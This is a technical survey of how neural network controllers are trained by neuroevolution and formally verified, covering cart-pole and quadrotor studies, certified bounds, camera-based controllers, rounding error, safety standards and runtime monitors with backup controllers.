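Suppose one method produces seven perfect controllers and three that fail every episode in ten runs, while another produces ten controllers that each fail in 30% of episodes. Both have an average episode success rate of 70%. With the first method, an engineer can discard the three failures and keep a perfect controller, so the low success rate over runs wastes computing time. Every controller from the second method is unsafe, because a low success rate over episodes means crashes.

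Pole balancing, for years the standard test of neuroevolution (the evolutionary training of neural networks), shows how much accuracy and success rates can differ. The controller pushes a cart to keep one or two hinged poles upright. In 2002 Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced NEAT, which evolves a network's connections as well as its weights. With two poles and full speed measurements, none of NEAT's runs failed, whereas 80% failed when they fixed the network's structure. In a harder version without speed measurements, a run counted as successful if its network could balance the poles from at least 200 of 625 starting states. NEAT's networks balanced them from 286 on average, so a typical successful network still failed from more than half of the starting states.

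A small number of trials is also weak evidence of a high success rate. A controller with a true success rate of 94.2% has a 5% chance of completing 50 episodes in a row, so 50 successes in 50 trials show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at least 94%. With one failure in 50, that lower bound falls to 91%. Showing a rate of at least 99% takes 299 successes without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to success rates across training runs.

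In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) retrain decision-tree controllers on counterexamples from a verifier. On the MountainCarContinuous task, this made an unsafe controller safe in 53 of 60 runs (88%), which supports a success rate of at least 79%. The uncertainty is about how often the method works. The verifier checks whether each of the 53 controllers meets its safety constraints, without needing test episodes.

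Like repeated retraining, evolution weakens a test based on episodes, because it selects the controllers that score best. A controller that completes 90% of episodes has a 0.5% chance of completing 50 in a row. But if a population contains 200 such controllers and each is tested on 50 episodes of its own, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The winner therefore needs to be tested again on new episodes.

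### Evolution against reinforcement learning

In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) compared evolution with gradient-based reinforcement learning on a cart with one pole and a quadrotor with 12 state variables. They wanted controllers small enough for a cheap microcontroller, so they used networks with only two hidden layers of 2 to 32 units.

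Their evolution strategy adds random noise ζ to the weights θ, subtracts the same noise from another copy, and scores both copies:

θ ← θ + (α/t) Σ [h(θ + ηζ) − h(θ − ηζ)] ζ

Here t is the number of copies, η scales the noise and α sets the step size. If adding the noise gives a better score than subtracting it, the weights move in the direction of the noise. The score h is the total reward minus penalties for breaking safety limits, such as a maximum pole angle of 0.8 radians.

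Once a controller stays within all limits in its training scenarios, a program tests it on random starting states and disturbances. The program adds any failed scenarios to the training set and resumes training. The controller passes if the test shows, with 99% confidence, that it fails in at most 1% of scenarios. A test that allows no failures needs 459 scenarios to show this. After the controller passes, the program enlarges the set of starting states and repeats the cycle.

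For reinforcement learning, Cao and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a standard method, with penalties for unsafe states. They also tried both methods with a fixed linear controller whose command the network only corrects. The table gives the number of network sizes, out of five, that passed the test:

| Task and control rate | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning + linear | Evolution | Evolution + linear |
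|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 50 Hz | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Cart-pole, 100 Hz | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Quadrotor, 50 Hz | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Quadrotor, 100 Hz | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

These figures are counts of network sizes, so they don't show how often repeated runs at the same size would succeed. Still, the gap on the quadrotor, ten passes against none, is too large to be luck. The test was also easier for the reinforcement learning controllers, which only had to stay within the safety limits from the original set of starting states, while the evolved controllers also had to reach a promised reward.

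But evolution had two large advantages. First, it used far more computing time. Reinforcement learning took about three hours on one processor core, while evolution took one to four hours for the cart-pole and sometimes more than ten for the quadrotor, on up to 1,000 cores. Ten hours on all 1,000 cores is 10,000 core-hours, over 3,000 times as much as reinforcement learning used. Second, only the evolved controllers trained on their own test failures, while reinforcement learning used random variations of the simulator. The experiment therefore shows that the whole procedure works very well for tiny networks, but not how much of this is due to evolution. Reinforcement learning also normally uses much larger networks, with up to 512 units per layer.

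Larger networks did not always do better under evolutionary training. On the quadrotor, the smallest networks failed the test, but among those that passed, larger ones tended to have a smaller set of safe starting states. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating a good direction from noise when a network has many weights.

The ranking changed on the real machines. Evolution with the linear controller had passed every simulated test, but its best quadrotor controller crashed at both control rates, while the controller from evolution alone completed the course. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the linear part, which they had designed from an inaccurate model of the drone. As with Zakrzewski's fuel gauge, the guarantee holds only for the simulation.

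### Using a certified bound as the score

Evolution can also score candidates using a bound proved by a verifier. Certified training optimizes such bounds with gradients, but the tightest ones are often awkward to differentiate.

The network N(x) = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is a weight close to zero, has a true minimum of 1 for x between −1 and 1. The standard linear bounds use a lower line of slope 0 if w is negative and slope 1 if w is positive, so the proved minimum is 1 for w = −0.01 but only 0.1 for w = 0.1. At w = 0.1, following the gradient increases w, which improves the bound slowly, although a small decrease to below zero would make it exact. A method that tries random changes in both directions can find that decrease.

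Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this on image classifiers. Their method, PGPE, perturbs the weights in both directions, much as Cao and colleagues' strategy does, and they describe it as comparable to neuroevolution. They trained the same small network with and without gradients. The table shows the percentage of test images for which a verifier could prove the right answer under all pixel changes up to the stated size:

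| Images and pixel change | Interval bounds, gradients | Linear bounds, gradients | Linear bounds, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.1 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 91.5 |
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-10 photos, 2/255 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photos, 8/255 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

With linear bounds, PGPE beat gradient training in three of the four tests. It beat the best gradient result only for small pixel changes, and only narrowly. PGPE started from networks that gradient descent had already trained, so its results depend partly on gradient training.

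On an even smaller network, they used the bounds of α-CROWN, which they treat as non-differentiable because computing them involves a search for the best slopes. This certified 85.15% of the images, about 15 more per 10,000 than the 85.00% for PGPE with plain linear bounds. Gradient training reached 82.5% with interval bounds and 68.5% with linear ones. In principle, the score could come from a full branch-and-bound verifier.

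The benefit seems to come more from smoothing the jumps than from avoiding gradients. A second method, which averages the gradients at two randomly perturbed copies of the network, certified 91.9% of the digits in the first test and was up to 40 times faster than PGPE.

PGPE's main weakness is that it explores few directions per step. With 256 candidates it explores 128, while an image classifier has many thousands of weights. This matters less for control, where networks can be much smaller. By Balauca and colleagues' rule of two candidates per weight, a controller with 177 parameters, like those of Ledesma Martin and Pauli, would need only 354 candidates to cover every direction.

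### Do evolved controllers make proofs easier?

A proof about a finished network, such as one from Zakrzewski's corner method, holds however training found the weights, but some weights make the network harder to verify. Suppose evolution places two Gaussian units with σ = 0.2 only 0.01 apart, and least squares gives them weights of 50 and −50. Their sum peaks at about 1.5 and has a slope of at most 12.5, but adding the units' maximum slopes separately gives a Lipschitz constant of 303. If these units dominate the network, a grid check with four inputs that uses this constant would need over 300,000 times as many cells as one that uses the true maximum slope. Adding a penalty on Σ|wᵢ|/σᵢ to the score that evolution optimizes can discourage such pairs.

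The certified error bound itself would be a better score, though it takes longer to compute. Verifying Castillo and colleagues' full budget of 60,000 candidates at two seconds each would take 33 hours on one processor. It would be faster to score candidates with quick linear bounds and run the full verifier only on the winner. The proved bound would hold for that network no matter how many others the program tried.

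Closed-loop safety can be proved after training. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) start with a trained network that steers a simulated car along a path. They run simulations from random starting states and use a linear program to fit a candidate function to the resulting trajectories. They choose one of the function's level sets as the barrier and use a solver to check the barrier conditions. The procedure doesn't require gradients of the network's training loss, so it suits a controller evolved with CMA-ES as well as any other.

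*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) describes training a controller and its barrier together by backpropagation, again for a car that follows a path. This steers the controller towards behaviour that the barrier can certify, whereas a controller evolved only for reward may have no barrier that the program can find. Evolution could do the same by penalising violations of the barrier conditions in the score.

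In 2022, Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli combined reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search for safer controllers, using unsafe states already visited to guide the mutations. They estimated violations from samples to keep the checks fast enough for the training loop, so the scores are not proofs.

The evidence on whether evolution helps or hinders verification is therefore thin. None of these studies compares verification times for evolved and gradient-trained controllers of the same size. Cao and colleagues' cart-pole controllers would be good first test cases. They have at most 64 hidden units and steer a system with four state variables, while Yarbrough and colleagues certified a four-state robot arm whose controller has 256. The cart-pole networks use hyperbolic tangents instead of ReLU units, so the verifier would have to bound curved activations, which several existing tools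 can do.

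## Where can learned controllers not yet be verified?

Today's tools can probably verify a cart-pole controller with four state variables and a few dozen hidden units. Proofs become harder or impossible with more state variables, longer time horizons, networks with memory, uncertain equations or camera images. Even a finished proof usually applies to exact real-number arithmetic rather than the rounded arithmetic computers use.

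### Many state variables

Most closed-loop proofs divide the state space into boxes, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as in the corner method. Dividing each of a quadrotor's 12 state variables into ten intervals gives 10¹² boxes.

Verifiers reduce this growth by choosing which axis to cut. Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN can multiply the slope of its linear bound along each axis by the width of the box along that axis, then cut the axis with the largest product. Suppose the bound is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the box is 1 wide in x₁ and 4 wide in x₂. The products are 3 and 0.4, so the verifier cuts x₁ even though the box is wider in x₂. If a condition depends strongly on only three of ten variables, the verifier rarely has to cut the other seven.

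Harapanahalli and colleagues verified a controller for a quadrotor with ten states, and Yarbrough and colleagues verified one for a robot arm with four. A robot with 30 joints has at least 60 states, an angle and a speed for each joint, which is far more than either system has.

### Long time horizons

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) note in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that reachability tools usually prove safety only for a limited time and slow down rapidly as that time increases. Induction avoids this limit by proving that if a system is safe now, it will also be safe at the next step.

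Their example is a car in a crosswind. At each step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network takes the latest reading s′ and the previous reading s, and changes the car's sideways velocity by c. The proof needs one fact about the network:

|c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25

This concerns a single evaluation, so a network verifier can check it. A short calculation shows why it is enough. Let p and p′ be the car's last two positions, v its velocity before the change and w′ the wind, so that p′ = p + v + w′. If the wind then changes by d, the next position is

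p″ = p′ + (v + c) + (w′ + d) = 2p′ − p + c + d

Now write the readings as s = p + e and s′ = p′ + e′, and the command as c = s − 2s′ + r with |r| < 1.25. The positions cancel:

p″ = e − 2e′ + r + d

The right-hand side is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3, so the next reading is within 3.25 and the fact about the network applies again. A car that starts at rest in the middle of the road, with no wind, never gets more than 3 units from the middle, even if the wind keeps strengthening.

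Finding such a property is the hard part. Here it takes a few lines of algebra, but for a nonlinear machine it usually means finding a Lyapunov function or barrier certificate. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a 2025 review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues for the particle physics laboratory, calls constructing valid certificates for large nonlinear networks an active research challenge.

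### Large and recurrent networks

According to Fink and colleagues, the best tools have verified properties of a single evaluation for networks with up to tens of thousands of ReLU units. Most general methods for closed loops do not scale to networks with many parameters, because the analysis has to pass through the network at every time step.

A recurrent network also has a memory, which it updates at each step and uses at the next. In a closed loop, this memory becomes part of the state. A car with two state variables and a controller with 64 memory units together have 66 state variables, and the 64 in memory have no known physical limits. One solution is to copy the network once for each time step, which turns it into a larger feedforward network. Akintunde and co-authors did this in 2019, but the method covers only a fixed number of steps, and the network grows with each one.

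### Equations that are only roughly right

A proof can cover an uncertain parameter if the engineer knows its range. Suppose the system from the stability proofs is ẋ = ax + u, with a between 0.8 and 1.2 instead of exactly 1. Under the law u = −2x, the deviation still shrinks at a rate of at least 0.8. But if the motor is limited to commands between −1 and 1, recovery is certain only from |x| < 0.83 instead of |x| < 1. A verifier can treat a as an extra input, but each parameter treated this way adds a dimension to the search.

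An effect missing from the equations is more dangerous. Suppose the motor responds with a lag τ:

ẋ = x + u
τu̇ = −2x − u

This loop is stable only if the lag τ is less than one second. With a lag of 1.5 seconds, its oscillations grow, although a proof that ignored the lag would imply that the loop is stable from every starting state.

Engineers can model such effects as a bounded disturbance, but they have to derive the bound from measurements of the real machine and an assumption such as the value of a Lipschitz constant.

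### Which images can a camera produce?

The domain of a controller that uses measured positions and speeds is a list of ranges, but a camera-based controller's domain is the set of images its camera might take. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from images of only 8 × 16 pixels. Specifying that network's inputs directly would require defining every image that looks like a runway.

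Allowing every possible image as input doesn't help, because a verifier would soon find one that makes the network steer off the runway but that no camera would ever take. With 256 shades of grey, 128 pixels give 2¹⁰²⁴ images, and almost all of them are meaningless noise.

Many proofs about image networks consider slight changes to each pixel of one photograph. This covers some sensor noise, but not a change in the light or skid marks on a runway, which can alter many pixels by a large amount. These proofs also show only that the network's answer is stable around that photograph, not that the answer is correct elsewhere.

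### Tiling a modelled scene

In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) define the possible images indirectly, by describing the world and the camera that produce them. Their world is a straight road with a centre line and two side lines. The camera's height is fixed, but its sideways offset ranges from −40 to 40 units of about 5 centimetres each, and its angle ranges from −60 to 60 degrees. A network estimates the offset and angle from a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels.

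Their program, Tiler, works as follows:

1. Divide the offsets and angles into small rectangular tiles.
2. For each pixel, trace the ray from the camera to the scene and find the darkest and brightest values it can take within the tile.
3. Use a mixed-integer program to bound the network's output for all images within these pixel ranges.
4. Compare the output range with the true range of offsets and angles in the tile.

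Suppose a tile covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 and the network's output there lies between 9.7 and 10.6. The error is at most 0.6, the difference between 10.6 and 10.0. Even the error bound for a perfect network would be 0.1, the width of the tile.

Tiler checked 960,000 tiles, each 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, in about 15 hours on 40 processors. It proved that the error was at most 12.66 units (about 63 centimetres) for the offset and 7.13 degrees for the angle. Across 99% of the domain, however, the offset error was at most 2.65 units. Sampling found errors as large as 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees, so most of the 12.66-unit bound reflects the network's own mistakes.

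Smaller tiles give tighter bounds, but there are more of them. Larger tiles don't always save time. The total time rose again for tiles larger than 0.2 units, because more ReLUs could be either on or off within each tile.

This bounds the error of a vision network, but only in a world without shadows, bends or other cars, and only for single images, not the motion of a car. Yang and Rinard expect the method to work for other problems with few state variables and an observation process that engineers can model precisely.

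*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) extends this approach to closed loops. Its method splits a scene into objects, moves each one geometrically, and bounds every pixel of the recombined picture. The tests use CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot, which are standard simulated tasks with simple drawn scenes. The method relies on a list of objects and their movements, and no such list exists for a real street.

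### Generated images of a runway

If nobody can write down a formula for the images, a network can learn to produce them. Katz and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones.

The GAN was trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other differences between images, such as how much of the centre-line dash is visible. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives a single network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle.

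The proof divides the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering angle, and the equations of motion determine which cells the aircraft can reach next. An aircraft that starts on the runway, heading within 10 degrees of straight, reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds. The set of reachable cells then stops changing, so the guarantee has no time limit.

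To make this possible, researchers had simplified the problem considerably. They had replaced the GAN's generator with a smaller network trained to copy it. They had also simplified the pictures, which were originally in colour and measured 200 × 360 pixels (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*).

The proof's main weakness is that it covers only images the generator can make. One generator that Katz and colleagues tried produced only views between the dashes of the centre line. A proof using that generator would have left out the dashes, and might have been easier for that reason. Katz and colleagues also excluded the most extreme values of the two extra inputs because these produced unrealistic images.

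The chosen generator was evaluated by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. If every real image were within a distance r of a generated image for the same state, and the controller's steering had Lipschitz constant K, the steering for the two images could differ by at most Kr. That bound could extend the proof to real images. But the training images all come from one 200-metre stretch of simulated runway, so the measured distances give no limit for a different runway or for rain.

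### Emergency braking since 2024

Cai and colleagues introduced a harder benchmark, in which a car must use a camera to stop before it hits an obstacle. They replaced the camera with a GAN, and their verification left 38% of the starting states undecided for grey images.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) decided all the cells. Its program first looks for crashes by simulation. It then follows the remaining states forwards in time and, where the resulting bounds are too loose, works backwards from the collision. The backward analysis accounted for 3,774 of the 6,536 cells proved safe.

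They also built a new camera model for colour images. This "world model" takes the car's state and a few physical conditions, such as the lighting, and produces an image. The proof then covers a stated range of conditions, whereas the extra inputs of a GAN have no clear meaning. The 10,000 cells cover distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second:

| Analysis and camera model | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
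|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, grey GAN | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, grey GAN | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour world model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The crashes are little evidence about the network, because even full braking, at 7.9 m/s², can't prevent a collision from about 32% of the starting states. The time limit of 11.9 seconds is not a weakness, because the car stops within that time from any of the starting speeds.

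The camera models are a more serious problem. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the grey GAN's images scored only 0.45 against the simulator's, so the complete proof relies on a poor approximation of the camera. The colour world model scored 0.82, but its analysis is unfinished. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that their model matches the camera it replaces. The training images were also simulated, and how much they differ from images of a real road has not been measured.

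Verification also required simplifying the part of the controller that estimates distance. The original uses attention, the operation behind transformers, and verifiers compute only loose bounds on it. In about ten GPU-hours, the verifier handled 120 cells with a simpler convolutional network but only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The simpler network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for the attention network.

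*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) makes verification easier by using a world model that produces exactly one image for each state. This removes unrealistic variation, but the proof then can't cover changes in weather or light.

### From exact arithmetic to a running program

Computers round the result of almost every operation, so the deployed network differs slightly from the one in the proof. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, bound this difference. If each operation has a relative error of at most u, then n operations in a row have a combined relative error of at most

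nu/(1 − nu)

For 1,000 operations, the worst-case bound on rounding error is about 0.00006 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, but 0.95 in 16-bit, which is too large to be useful. If the rounding errors average out to zero, a probabilistic bound grows with √n instead of n, where n is the number of operations. In the 16-bit case, this bound is 0.064 and holds with 99.9% probability. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with suitable probabilities, guarantees that the errors average out this way, but ordinary rounding doesn't.

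For a small controller in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding error is usually tiny compared with an ε of 0.01. It matters more where a proof has almost no margin, as in Lyapunov conditions close to the target. The order of operations can also matter. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* uses such effects to build networks that behave differently in use from what a verifier has proved.

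Engineers often store weights with fewer bits to save memory and energy, which changes the network much more. *Weight-Rounding Error in Deep Neural Networks* (Šíma and Vidnerová) presents a worst-case error bound for a three-layer network with weights rounded to 16 bits. The widest error interval was about ±0.015 after the first layer, ±2.6 after the second and ±85 after the third. On the test data, the actual error was below 0.1.

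The paper that introduces AppMax proves that finding the exact maximum error from rounding a network's weights is NP-hard, even for two layers. AppMax finds the largest error in regions around sample points, which is a better test than the samples alone but doesn't cover the whole domain. A simpler solution is to round the weights first and verify the rounded network. The proof then needs no bound on the change in weights, but it must still account for rounding during the calculation.

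### Checking the proof itself

A verifier can contain bugs, and a handwritten proof can contain errors. An interactive theorem prover reduces the risk of proof errors by checking every logical step. Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind result in four of these provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Their language, Vehicle, translates one statement about the network into the forms needed by the training software, the network verifier and the theorem prover.

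This removes a weak point in the work of Teuber and colleagues, who used different tools for the network and the physics and combined the results by hand. If the tools had used different units, for example, neither would have reported an error. Daggitt and colleagues also used Rocq to prove that a medical device with a neural controller, whose behavior follows differential equations, stays safe indefinitely. They believe this is the first such proof in a general-purpose theorem prover.

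An outside verifier still supplies the fact about the network, so the whole chain would be checkable only with a proof-producing solver. Another option is to analyse the code that will run on the final device. According to Fink and colleagues, software model checkers can find bugs introduced when engineers translate the design into code, but they don't scale to large or deep networks.

### What safety standards ask for

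Industrial standards are only beginning to address learned components. IEC 61511 governs the safety systems of process plants, such as automatic shutdowns. In their 2025 review, Fink and colleagues report that it does not cover the use of neural networks in these systems. They name three newer documents that address machine learning: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 on functional safety. All three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems.

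Someone still has to decide what to prove. In the workflow that Fink and colleagues draw from these documents, a safety engineer states the hazard, a control engineer turns it into a precise limit, and a specialist translates that limit into a verifier's language. The translation isn't always obvious. To find out whether a cooling-tower controller at CERN could reach a certain range of fan speeds, engineers used a verifier to try to prove that it never would. They wanted a counterexample, which would show that the controller could reach that range.

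Aviation has European guidance on learning assurance, and SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE have also started joint work on a machine learning standard.

### A monitor and a backup controller

If a network is too complex to verify, engineers can instead prove that a backup controller will take over in time. A monitor checks the system's state at regular intervals and switches to a simple, verified controller if the state gets too close to danger.

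The system ẋ = x + u, with commands between −1 and 1, shows what this costs. Suppose the deviation must stay within 0.9. The backup controller can always bring the system back from there, but between two checks the network might push outwards with full force. Starting from x, the deviation after a time T would be

(x + 1)eᵀ − 1

The backup must take over at 0.72 if checks run every 0.1 seconds, and at 0.15 if they run every half second. In the second case, the network would control only a small part of the range. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.05, each limit falls by 0.05.

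A monitor's safety proof doesn't depend on the network, so the network can be huge, recurrent or still learning. This makes a monitor the best option for many large controllers. But the proof doesn't guarantee performance, because a bad network could trigger the backup constantly.

The method also needs a safe action and a reliable measurement of the state. A taxiing aircraft can brake safely, but two aircraft on a collision course have no equally simple option. A monitor for a camera-based controller needs another sensor, such as satellite navigation, because otherwise it relies on the same images as the network.

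Tiler's pixel ranges could provide a partial alternative. A program can check whether a new image fits the ranges of any tile, and hand over control if it doesn't. An image that fits is close to one for which the network's answer is provably accurate, but it might still show something outside the modelled world.

### The strongest guarantees so far

| Type of controller | Strongest guarantee demonstrated | What it leaves out |
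|---|---|---|
| Predictive control law copied by a network, four states | Limits always respected and the state settles near the target (Alsmeier and colleagues) | A Lipschitz constant estimated from samples |
| Small network, four states, known equations | Stability of a robot arm near its target (Yarbrough and colleagues) | Changes in load, sensor errors |
| Small network, ten states, known equations | Quadrotor trajectories converge within a region (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | Proof that the drone stays in the region |
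| Network that chooses from a list of advisories | No collision, without a time limit, for two of eight networks and level intruders (Teuber and colleagues) | The advisory "clear of conflict" |
| Network in a simple discrete system | Car stays on the road forever, checked in four theorem provers (Daggitt and colleagues) | Realistic vehicle dynamics |
| Recurrent network | Properties over a fixed number of steps (Akintunde and co-authors) | Everything after the last step |
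| Network that keeps learning | Bounded tracking error (Liu and colleagues) | Proof of the assumed approximation error |
| Camera-based taxiing | Aircraft reaches the centre of the runway and stays there (Katz and colleagues) | Images the generator can't make |
| Camera-based braking | Every starting cell decided for grey images (Akinwande and colleagues) | Any proved link to a real camera |
| Any network with a monitor and verified backup | The safety of the backup's region | Performance, and failures of the monitor's sensors |
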